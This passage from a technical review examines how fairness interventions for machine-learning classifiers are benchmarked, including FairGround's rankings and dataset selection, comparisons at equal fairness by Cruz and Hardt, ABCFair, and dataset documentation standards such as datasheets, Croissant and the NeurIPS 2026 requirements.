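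One entry looks like a misprint. Disparate Impact Remover ranks first on demographic parity in the small open collection and in two larger ones of 16 and 32 datasets. All three are subsets of the full corpus of 44, so it should have ranked first there too, unless the researchers used different scenarios for the full corpus.

Coming first at least once is also a very low bar. Four methods come first on the three standard datasets, which would be impossible if each dataset had a single winner. The count must therefore include individual splits, several scenarios per dataset, or ties. If it includes individual splits, one lucky split is enough. Suppose that a weak method has a 5% chance of coming first in any split. Over n independent splits, the chance that it does so at least once is:

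1 − 0.95ⁿ

With three datasets and five splits each, an intervention has 15 chances to win and a probability of about 54% of winning at least once. With 44 datasets, it has 220 chances and is almost certain to win at least once. A larger collection would therefore have more different winners even if all the datasets were alike.

The number of datasets can't be the whole explanation, because three of the collections have five datasets each but seven, six and five different winners. The collection with seven is FairGround's own, and it was bound to do well on this test because Simson and colleagues' selection algorithm looks for scenarios on which the interventions perform differently. ABCFair's five tables all come from one census survey, yet every intervention except LFR comes first on them at least once. Some of those tables have over a million rows, so LFR may have lost because its runs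 failed.

It is also unclear which post-processing method the experiment tested. The text refers to the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, but the table lists "CalibratedEqOdds", which is a different method. Calibrated equalized odds keeps scores calibrated, so that about 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the favourable label, but it generally can't equalize both kinds of error at once. Simson and colleagues took their implementations from AIF360, and the names in the table match that toolkit's, so the table is probably right. If so, the experiment provides no evidence about group-specific thresholds.

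Similar caution applies to the equalized odds results. The printed formula leaves out false positive rates. If the code follows it, a method could rank first on this measure while widening the gap in false positive rates between groups.

### Which properties of a dataset matter

To find out why the methods performed differently, Simson and colleagues trained a random forest for each intervention. Each forest predicted the intervention's effect in a scenario from computed properties of the data, such as its size, the share of missing values and the difference between the groups' base rates. They then measured how much each property contributed to the predictions.

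For equalized odds difference, the most important property on average was how well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute. Simson and colleagues measured this by training another random forest to make that prediction and computing its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the forest separates the two groups perfectly.

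This result is partly expected. If the classifier isn't given the sensitive attribute and the other columns contain no information about it, both groups will receive favourable predictions at about the same rate, so there is no demographic parity gap for an intervention to close. The importance scores also don't show direction, so we can't tell from them whether an intervention works better or worse when the group is easy to predict from the other columns.

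Differences in base rates were critical for some interventions and negligible for others. Adversarial Debiasing depended less than the others on how easily group membership could be predicted, and more on the proportions of binary and integer columns. Differences in scale between columns may explain this. FairGround doesn't rescale columns by default, and a neural network may train badly when some columns run from 0 to 1 and others into the thousands. If so, the importance score reflects a data preparation problem that rescaling might fix.

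According to Simson and colleagues, the forests captured substantial variation in the results. Properties of a dataset can't predict noise, so this is evidence that the differences between datasets aren't pure chance. However, many of the scenarios are closely related, because the corpus includes several variants of German Credit, Bank Marketing and each census task. A forest can do well on a scenario if it was trained on a near-copy, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with the same number of unrelated scenarios.

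### Two earlier comparisons

Unstable results had been reported before 2025. In 2019, Friedler and colleagues published an influential comparison in which both fairness and accuracy varied a great deal depending on how they split the rows into training and test sets. Simson and colleagues later reran this comparison on Bank Marketing.

Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, tested three interventions in nine experiments, each with a different dataset. The interventions were Reweighing and two post-processing methods, one for equalized odds and a more general one of their own called NLinProg. They used 100 training and test splits per experiment, far more than most comparisons, because they found that fewer left the error bars too wide to tell whether an intervention had worked.

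None of the three reduced unfairness consistently. In four experiments, on Adult, loan defaults, a heart study and MEPS, no method reached its fairness target. The equalized odds method had almost no effect on COMPAS, and NLinProg had almost none on Adult. In nearly all the experiments, fairness scores on the test rows varied widely, and interventions sometimes made a classifier less fair. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying that a fairness constraint fitted to the training rows adds variance and so may not hold on new rows. They also found that correcting only part of a gap could give fairer results on test data than trying to remove it completely.

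It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the datasets, because the fairness measure changed as well. Five experiments used the false omission rate, the share of people with an unfavourable prediction whose true label is favourable. The other four used three other measures. Reweighing aims at demographic parity, which was not the measure in any of the nine. All four experiments where every method fell short used measures that neither Reweighing nor the equalized odds method directly targets. However, NLinProg also fell short in those experiments, and it can target any of the measures.

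Agrawal and colleagues list gender as the sensitive attribute for Bank Marketing, but that dataset has no gender column, so readers can't tell which groups the experiment compared.

### Untuned classifiers

Most classifiers have settings, called hyperparameters, that the researcher chooses before training, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) argue in *FairPrep* that much of the instability in earlier comparisons came from leaving these at their default values. They inspected the code from Friedler and colleagues' study and found that it tuned the interventions but not the ordinary classifiers used as baselines or combined with pre- and post-processing interventions. An untuned classifier may fit the data badly, and its results may then vary a lot from split to split. Schelter and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original results directly, but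 they saw a similar level of variation with default settings, and their experiments suggest that the lack of tuning often causes it.

They also found that the code chose the interventions' settings by their scores on the test set, which makes the chosen method look better than it is. Suppose ten settings are equally good and chance moves each test score by about 2 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will score about 3 points too high on average. A method with many settings to try gains more from this than a method with few, so the practice can change a ranking as well as inflate the scores. Choosing the settings on a separate validation set avoids the problem.

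The study handled missing values before splitting the data, which can also let information from the test rows reach training. In practice it always dropped incomplete rows rather than filling in the missing values. In Adult, the country of birth is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people, so dropping the rows without it removes a larger share of the non-white group.

Later comparisons haven't fully dealt with these objections. Agrawal and colleagues kept the default settings so that their nine experiments would be comparable, a practice Schelter and colleagues had criticized a year earlier. Simson and colleagues don't describe any tuning either. FairGround's software also lists the step that fills in missing values before the step that splits the data, so its default medians may include the test rows. That flaw should hardly affect the results, since a median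 contains almost no information about any single person.

Tuning can explain why results change between splits of the same dataset. It can also explain some differences between datasets, because a default setting may work well on a table with 40,000 rows and poorly on one with 400. But it can't explain why gaps between groups are large in some tables and nearly absent in others.

### Differences between training runs

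Even a well-tuned learning procedure produces a somewhat different classifier each time the training rows change. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much this matters for individual people. They drew 101 random samples from the same training set, trained a model on each, and compared the models' predictions for every person in the test set. If B₀ of the B models predict one label and B₁ predict the other, a person's self-consistency is:

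self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ ÷ (B × (B − 1))

This is the share of pairs of models that agree. It is 1 if all 101 models give the same answer, and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models were almost evenly divided, so their prediction was effectively random, depending on which model was chosen. Predictions on Adult were much more stable, with most people scoring above 0.9, although they were less consistent for men than for women.

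Arbitrary predictions make fairness scores unstable too. Suppose a group has 100 members with the favourable label, and 25 of them have coin-toss predictions. If the tosses are independent, the group's true positive rate will typically move by about 2.5 percentage points from one model to the next, which is more than enough to reorder methods whose effects differ by 0.01.

Cooper and colleagues go further and conclude that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair before any intervention, once arbitrary predictions are taken into account. They reach this conclusion partly by using an ensemble that abstains when its models disagree too much. If they are right, many comparisons rank methods by how well they remove a gap that was mostly noise. The conclusion is less reassuring for the people on whom the ensemble abstains, since a court or a bank still has to decide their cases.

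Han and colleagues used their ten baseline runs per dataset to check which datasets have a gap to correct that stays consistent across runs. The table below gives some of the average gaps in percentage points, with standard deviations.

| Dataset and attribute | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 20.1 ± 4.0 | Yes |
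| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 | Yes |
| ACSIncome, race | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 6.2 ± 0.5 | Yes |
| German Credit, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 8.3 ± 6.1 | No |
| Bank Marketing, age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 6.2 ± 4.9 | No |
| KDD Census, race | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | No |

KDD Census, another table of US census records, has almost no gap. German Credit and Bank Marketing have gaps on average, but the gaps vary so much between runs that a single run may show almost none. Rankings from a comparison that includes these tables will therefore depend more on chance than rankings from one that uses ACSIncome.

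For COMPAS, Han and colleagues found a large and fairly steady gap between racial groups, but Cooper and colleagues found relatively small average differences in error rates. They used different classifiers and may have prepared the data differently (Han and colleagues' version has 405 features). Their results for other datasets are easier to reconcile, because both studies suggest that some popular benchmarks have little stable unfairness to remove.

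FairGround's published rankings combine splits and datasets, so they don't show how much of the instability is due to chance. The five splits per scenario would allow a direct check. The choice of dataset matters if rankings agree much better between two splits of the same scenario than between two different datasets, and the instability is mostly noise if they agree no better.

### Comparing methods at the same level of fairness

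Interventions usually reduce a gap between groups at some loss of accuracy, and they differ in how much accuracy they give up. Suppose method A has an accuracy of 0.82 and an equalized odds difference of 0.12, while method B has an accuracy of 0.79 and a difference of 0.04. A ranks first on accuracy and B on fairness. But if adjusting A's thresholds lowers its difference to 0.04 and leaves its accuracy at 0.80, A is more accurate than B at the same level of fairness, and the original fairness ranking reflected only the trade-off each method made.

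*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that many comparisons with group-specific thresholds have been distorted. Researchers typically used the thresholds to equalize error rates exactly, while the competing methods equalized them only roughly and so kept more accuracy. The methods also often started from different classifiers, so a newer method could score higher because its underlying classifier was better.

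To correct for both problems, Cruz and Hardt choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy subject to a limit r:

equalized odds difference ≤ r

With r = 0 the error rates must be equal, and a larger r allows a larger gap. Their definition covers both true and false positive rates. With no limit on the gap, the same procedure shows how accurate a model could be if fairness didn't matter. They call this "unprocessing" because it undoes the effect of a fairness intervention on the predictions, so the underlying scores can be compared.

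The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained 1,000 models on each task, using 20 combinations of classifiers and interventions with 50 random choices of settings for each.
2. They unprocessed every model on a validation set and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
3. They adjusted that model's thresholds for each value of r, in steps of 0.01.
4. They compared the results with all 1,000 original models on a separate test set.

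The study used the five folktables census tasks, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each, and a version of MEPS with 49,075 rows. Race was the sensitive attribute. Each census task was run once with four racial groups and once with only white and Black people, which together with MEPS made 11 scenarios. There were 11,000 models in total. The interventions were LFR, Correlation Remover (which removes the linear relationship between the features and the group), two versions of the reductions method, and FairGBM. FairGBM adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another.

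In all 11 scenarios, adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The underlying model always used gradient boosting. With four racial groups, the most accurate model had no fairness intervention on two of the census tasks but started out with one on the other three. Unprocessing mattered on those three because the model's original predictions had been constrained.

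The result fits a theorem in Hardt and colleagues' 2016 paper, which shows that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, setting a separate threshold on those scores for each group is close to the best possible way to equalize error rates. Other researchers have constructed cases where thresholds do worse, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. Some caution is warranted because Hardt helped invent the method that performed best, although Cruz also helped develop FairGBM, one of the methods it outperformed. Cruz and Hardt released their code and the results for every model, so others can check the comparison.

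The contrast with FairGround is clearest for LFR. Simson and colleagues list it among the methods that tend to rank well. Cruz and Hardt found that it could make error rates nearly equal, but only with a large loss of accuracy, and none of its models came near the best combinations of accuracy and equal error rates. Such a method ranks well on fairness alone but badly when methods are compared at equal fairness. Unequal stopping points could also make rankings differ between datasets, since the same default setting may produce a gap of 0.02 on one dataset and 0.10 on another.

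### What remains for the choice of datasets

If Cruz and Hardt's result holds generally, a researcher who wants equal error rates doesn't need to worry much about which datasets a comparison used, because the same method would come first or tie for first on all of them. Their evidence is strong for large census tables, but five of their six datasets come from one survey, and they tested only five interventions, including just two of FairGround's seven (LFR and Grid Search Reduction). They also studied only error rates, so the result doesn't cover demographic parity. Group thresholds also require the group of each new person, which a bank or an employer may not know or be allowed to use.

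The choice of methods can also change which one performs best. Han and colleagues compared methods that act during training and found the best balance of accuracy and fairness with HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between the predictions and the group. Neither FairGround nor Cruz and Hardt tested HSIC, and Han and colleagues left out post-processing methods. The three studies therefore disagree less than they appear to.

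Whether interventions can be usefully compared still depends on the dataset. When Cruz and Hardt reduced ACSIncome from four racial groups to two, the equalized odds difference of the most accurate model fell from 0.38 to 0.16. On ACSMobility and ACSEmployment with two groups, the difference was below 0.01 before any correction. Cruz and Hardt advise against using either task with two groups, since almost any method would look fair. FairGround reduces every sensitive attribute to two groups by default, which may be one reason so many of its interventions had so little effect.

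Cruz and Hardt's conclusion is least certain for small datasets. MEPS was their smallest table, and its results had the widest margins of error. Cruz and Hardt suggest that models trained on less data may also be further from the best possible predictions, in which case the theorem gives less support to thresholds. They left out German Credit because of its size, age and coding errors, and COMPAS because of measurement bias and leaked labels. These are good reasons to avoid both datasets, but leaving them out means the study can't settle what happens on two of the three tables fairness researchers use most.

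Setting a separate threshold for each group could be difficult on German Credit. According to Grömping's correction, the original code table reversed the two foreign-worker labels, so the dataset has only 37 foreign workers, four of them labelled "bad". A validation set with 20% of the rows would contain, on average, about seven foreign workers and fewer than one labelled "bad". That is too few to set a reliable threshold for the group, so a method that doesn't need separate thresholds might do better.

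## Attempts to fix the records and the comparisons

Readers could use better records to find out what someone had done to a table before an experiment and which groups the researchers compared, though the records would not make up for German Credit's small size. Some researchers have written better descriptions of existing datasets, others have built software that makes these choices visible, and another team has redesigned the comparison.

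### Datasheets

In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet that answers a standard list of questions. According to Fabris and colleagues, the list has over fifty questions on why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and preprocessed it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. In the same year, Holland and colleagues proposed the dataset nutrition label, which consists mainly of figures, such as the distribution of values in each column.

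The people who create a dataset are best placed to write its datasheet, as Ding and colleagues did for their new version of Adult. For older tables, someone else has to write it later. Fabris and colleagues wrote a datasheet and a nutrition label for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but doing the same for every dataset in their survey would have taken too much work, so they wrote short descriptions of the others, which they call "data briefs". Each brief covers the dataset's purpose, its features (especially sensitive ones), the origin of its labels and the intended prediction task. It also lists the fairness problems studied with the dataset, which makes it easier to find alternatives to the usual tables.

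These documents can show where a table came from and which columns researchers should avoid, such as sex in German Credit, but not reasons that nobody wrote down, such as why the target in the law school table has a cut-off of 3. They also describe a dataset in general, whereas a researcher downloads one particular copy. The datasheet for Adult is little help to someone who has unknowingly downloaded the copy with five age codes, and OpenML's entry for that copy, by Kohavi and Becker, doesn't link to the datasheet.

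### What OpenML exports in Croissant

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The consortium MLCommons released it in early 2024, and Bischl and colleagues report that OpenML helped to create it. According to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, a description generally refers to the data files instead of containing the data. It also lists each column and its type. The format's developers point out in *Croissant* (2024) that adding a description doesn't require changing the data. A repository can therefore describe the datasets it already hosts.

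OpenML creates a Croissant file automatically whenever someone creates or edits a dataset, and anyone can download the file from the dataset's page. The file covers Croissant's "core" fields, which include the name, licence, files and columns, and this is enough for a program to load the table. No required core field records a sensitive attribute, a reference group or a favourable label.

A separate extension for responsible AI has fields for a dataset's collection, preprocessing, known biases and suitable uses. OpenML leaves these fields empty for every table it hosts, including Adult and *credit-g*. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, warns authors in its 2026 hosting guidelines that OpenML and the three other recommended platforms fill in only the core fields.

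Automatic conversion can't improve on the entry it starts from. In the record for the first version of Adult, the creator field is empty, although the description opens with the names of Kohavi and Becker. The warning that someone altered the columns also appears only in the description. The Croissant file for Bank Marketing presumably has the column names V1 to V16, as OpenML's entry does.

In November 2024, Bolleman, Castro and colleagues checked Croissant metadata files from OpenML, Kaggle and Hugging Face for *Assessment of metadata descriptors of AI-ready datasets*. They found inconsistent use of the format and some missing mandatory fields. Their results are preliminary, concern the life sciences and aren't broken down by platform, so OpenML's files may be better or worse than the others.

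### What NeurIPS requires

NeurIPS made Croissant files compulsory for dataset papers in 2025. It later reported that 11.9% of that year's submissions had initially lacked a licence, 4.9% a description and 3.5% a web address. Very few authors used the responsible-AI extension, which was still optional. NeurIPS also surveyed 155 reviewers and found that 11% had relied on the papers without looking at the datasets. Poor documentation is a particular problem with such reviewers because they would not notice a discrepancy between the paper and the data.

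The rules became stricter in 2026. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that every dataset submission must include responsible-AI fields. The NeurIPS guidelines list eight, and leaving them out may be grounds for rejection. Two would be especially useful for the tables on OpenML:

- "Source datasets" links a table to the one from which someone derived it.
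- "Provenance activities" covers collection, labelling and preprocessing, including any cleaning or filtering.

To complete these fields, the uploader of the law school table would have had to link to the copy in fairml and describe the changes to race and grades. An earlier version of the NeurIPS guidelines listed 20 fields, including separate ones for missing data and how it was filled in. The shorter list is easier to complete, but authors can more easily forget to mention missing values now that there is no separate field for them. Authors must also disclose whether the data covers sensitive matters such as gender or health, but they don't have to specify a reference group or a favourable label.

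The requirement applies to people who submit a dataset, including a processed version of an existing one. Researchers who test a new intervention on OpenML's copy of Adult aren't submitting a dataset, so they don't need to document it. Even the new files may not reach OpenML, because authors upload them to the conference's review site and the guidelines have no step for adding them to the dataset's page. This should be fixable, since NeurIPS has already suggested that platforms support the extra fields, and Joaquin Vanschoren, one of the track's chairs, also helps run OpenML.

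### A proposal to change OpenML itself

Tschalzev and colleagues want OpenML to separate raw tables from preprocessed ones. Each preprocessed copy would refer to its raw table and come with a description of the preprocessing. This would replace the current version numbers, which have already led one popular benchmark to mistakenly use preprocessed copies instead of the originals.

They also propose a default task for each raw table. Like existing OpenML tasks, it would contain a target and fixed splits. It would also include a preprocessing protocol, a method for tuning classifiers, a default measure, any processing of the predictions and the score of a strong baseline. Researchers could criticize the default, revise it or define their own task. Since checking every table on OpenML would be tedious, the work would start with a curated benchmark.

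The proposal would solve most of the problems with the copies of Adult. But it is designed for prediction research, so a default task for fairness would also need to specify a favourable label and groups.

### FairGround's package

FairGround's Python package already records most of the choices that OpenML leaves out. Its page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), *FairML Datasets*, shows how to load any of the 44 datasets with a few lines of code. Simson and colleagues annotated each dataset by hand with 35 fields, including its usual features, target and sensitive attributes. One field contains the favourable label, the target value that is good for "any person impacted by a system built using this data". The package computes another 27 fields from the data, such as the share of missing values and the base rate of each group.

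Each variant of a dataset has its own identifier, a base name shared with the other variants, and a note on how it differs from them. The identifier "bank_full" in a paper therefore refers to only one of the four Bank Marketing files. Downloading from the original source avoids any changes made by an OpenML uploader, but the source may later replace or remove the file. Simson and colleagues reduce this risk by releasing prepared copies of the datasets with permissive licences.

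The package also turns preprocessing decisions into settings:

| Decision | Options | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Which columns to keep | All, or those that researchers usually use | The usual ones |
| Missing values | Drop the columns, drop the rows or fill the gaps | Median for numbers, a placeholder for categories |
| Reducing the target to two labels | By the annotated good value, or the commonest value against the rest | The good value, if there is one |
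| Several sensitive attributes | Separate, or combined into one with two groups | Separate, but combined in the two-group version of the data |
| Groups within an attribute | Unchanged, or majority and minority | Majority and minority in the two-group version |
| Categorical features | Unchanged, or yes-or-no columns | Yes-or-no columns, with at most 200 values per original column |

Researchers can document most of their preprocessing in one sentence by reporting the dataset identifier, the package version and any settings they changed. Readers can then rerun the steps and export the table after each one.

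Two of the FairGround researchers made the annotations with help from assistants, and a third reviewed a random subset. FairGround's copy of Communities and Crime has 1,993 rows, one fewer than the copy in Hirzel and Feffer's suite, and its copy of Adult is also one row short. The software may be reading the first row of data as column names. Losing one row hardly matters, and anyone can check for the error in the public code.

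### How FairGround selects datasets

Running every method on 136 scenarios is impractical for most researchers, so FairGround comes with smaller collections. An algorithm selects scenarios on which the interventions behave differently, because testing on two scenarios adds little if the same methods help and harm in both.

The algorithm starts from the delta scores of the seven interventions on the four measures. For every pair of scenarios a and b, it computes r(a, b), the Spearman correlation between their delta scores. It then works as follows:

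1. For each scenario a, compute the average correlation with the other M − 1 scenarios, and start the collection with the scenario that has the lowest average:

average(a) = sum of r(a, b) over all other scenarios b ÷ (M − 1)

2. For each remaining scenario j, compute the average correlation with the n scenarios already in the collection C:

average(j, C) = sum of r(i, j) over all i in C ÷ n

3. Add the scenario with the lowest average, and remove all other scenarios based on the same dataset.
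4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the collection has k scenarios, or until no remaining average is below a limit τ.

Here is an invented example with three scenarios, each from a different dataset:

| | Loans | Income | Health | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | – | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.8 | – | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Health | −0.2 | 0.1 | – | −0.05 |

Health has the lowest average correlation, so the algorithm selects it first. It selects Loans next because Loans has a correlation of −0.2 with Health, compared with 0.1 for Income. Income's average correlation with the two selected datasets is (0.1 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.45. This is above the limit of τ = 0, so the algorithm stops and leaves Income out, because the interventions behave much the same on it as on Loans. With k = 3, it would include all three datasets.

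This kind of algorithm is called greedy because it takes the best next step and never undoes an earlier one. It may miss a better combination, but it avoids comparing the roughly 360 million ways of choosing five scenarios from 136. With k = 5, it selected two census tasks, heart disease, US mortgage applications and a table of police stops in New York. With τ = 0, it selected 22 scenarios.

The main weakness is that the selection depends on the seven interventions and the default preprocessing that Simson and colleagues used. Adding an eighth method or changing how the software fills in missing values would change the correlations and could change the collection. Scenarios that separate the original seven may not be informative about a new method that works differently.

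Noise could also influence the selection. If no method has much effect in a scenario, the ranking of methods is close to random and correlates weakly with the rankings in other scenarios, so the algorithm may select that scenario. Rebuilding the collections from different random splits would show how often this happens.

Related entries also reduce the variety of the larger collection. Of its 22 entries, six come from folktables, three are versions of COMPAS, three of German Credit, and two of Communities and Crime. The algorithm removes other scenarios from the same dataset but counts variants as separate datasets. A near-copy can then get in because the algorithm uses only the average correlation with the collection's members. In a collection of ten, correlations of −0.11 with nine members are enough to offset a correlation of 0.9 with the tenth. Allowing only one variant of each dataset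 would be a simple improvement.

### ABCFair

Defrance and colleagues argue that finding the best method for each dataset is of limited practical use, because the right comparison depends on the problem someone wants to solve. Their benchmark, ABCFair, can be adapted to four features of the problem:

- the stage at which someone can intervene, since an outside company may have no access to the training data
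- the groups to compare
- the measure of fairness
- the output, which may be a yes-or-no decision or a score for a human decision maker to consider

The groups can take three forms. The "binary" form has two groups. The "parallel" form checks several attributes one at a time, such as sex and then race, while the "intersectional" form compares combinations, such as Black women and white men. To measure unfairness, ABCFair finds the group whose rate is furthest from the overall rate, in relative terms:

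violation = largest value of |group's rate ÷ overall rate − 1|

If 40% of all people and 30% of one group receive the favourable prediction, that group's demographic parity violation is |0.30 ÷ 0.40 − 1| = 0.25. The same model can look nearly fair or very unfair depending on how the groups are defined. On ACSPublicCoverage, a model without an intervention had a violation, measured on scores, of 0.046 with binary groups, 0.17 with parallel groups and 0.48 with intersectional groups.

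Like Cruz and Hardt, Defrance and colleagues set a limit on unfairness and compare how well each method predicts within that limit. Pre-processing interventions had difficulty meeting the strictest limits. Learning Fair Representations met them in some settings, but its AUC was 63%, compared with 81.2% without an intervention.

The results also depended on the type of output. With yes-or-no predictions and two groups, group-specific thresholds were about 79% accurate, the same as the model without an intervention. With scores, their AUC was only 69.5%, because the method produces decisions and isn't designed to preserve a useful score. Cruz and Hardt's case for thresholds therefore applies to automatic decisions, and someone who needs scores for a loan officer may prefer another method.

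### Testing on better labels

SchoolPerformance, a small table that other researchers had built from the Student Performance data, has two sets of labels, one of guesses and one of real results. In ABCFair, Defrance and colleagues tested their classifiers on each set.

Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate on the real results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the real results, so a conventional comparison would have favoured the wrong methods.

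If people wrongly guess that a girl will fail, an intervention that changes the classifier's prediction for her to a pass makes it less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate against the real results. A method that changes few predictions stays accurate against the guesses because it repeats their errors.

The finding rests on one small table and five random splits, so it needs repeating elsewhere. Defrance and colleagues also accept that the real results probably contain some bias. In some fields, nobody can collect a full set of true outcomes. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the accuracy a fairness intervention loses on ordinary benchmark labels is the accuracy it really loses.

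ABCFair doesn't improve the records of the tables it uses. The census tables are already well documented, but someone who added a table from OpenML would still have to find out where it came from and what its labels mean.

### What better benchmarks cannot supply

A common objection to all this work is that fairness depends on how people use a prediction, which a benchmark can't capture. Even a perfectly documented table doesn't determine whether a court should use predictions of reoffending, or what happens to people classed as high risk.

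Simson and colleagues warn that their work could encourage "a benchmarking culture overly focused on quantitative and superficial notions of fairness", and they describe their experiments as illustrations rather than definitive benchmarks. They defend the annotations by arguing that researchers make the choices involved anyway, usually without mentioning them. Defrance and colleagues call their own view of fairness "highly technical" and leave it to practitioners to choose a measure that suits the real problem.

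These replies concede the objection, but they also show how the tools can help. A tool that requires a favourable label makes its user consider who benefits from the prediction and how, although only someone who understands the decision can answer that question.

NeurIPS takes a similar approach in its 2026 call for papers, asking authors to explain which claims a dataset supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations.

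### What to report about an OpenML dataset

Authors don't have to wait for OpenML to add new fields. They can record the main choices in a short table, as in this example for an experiment that compares women and men in Adult:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | OpenML 1590, *adult*, version 2 |
| Source | UCI; originally the US Current Population Survey, March 1994 |
| Target rule | Annual income above 50,000 dollars, as supplied |
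| Favourable label | ">50K" |
| Groups | Men (reference group): 32,650, base rate 30.4%; women: 16,192, base rate 10.9%; both before dropping rows |
| Dropped rows | 3,620 with missing values, leaving 45,222 |
| Dropped columns | *fnlwgt* (survey weight) and *sex*, which is kept for measuring fairness |
| Code | Link to an archived copy, with software versions and random seeds |

The identifier is essential because OpenML has other tables called "adult". Authors who use OpenML's fixed splits should give the task number too.

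It is best to fill in the table from the data the classifier received, because documentation can be wrong, as it is for the maths grades in Lale.
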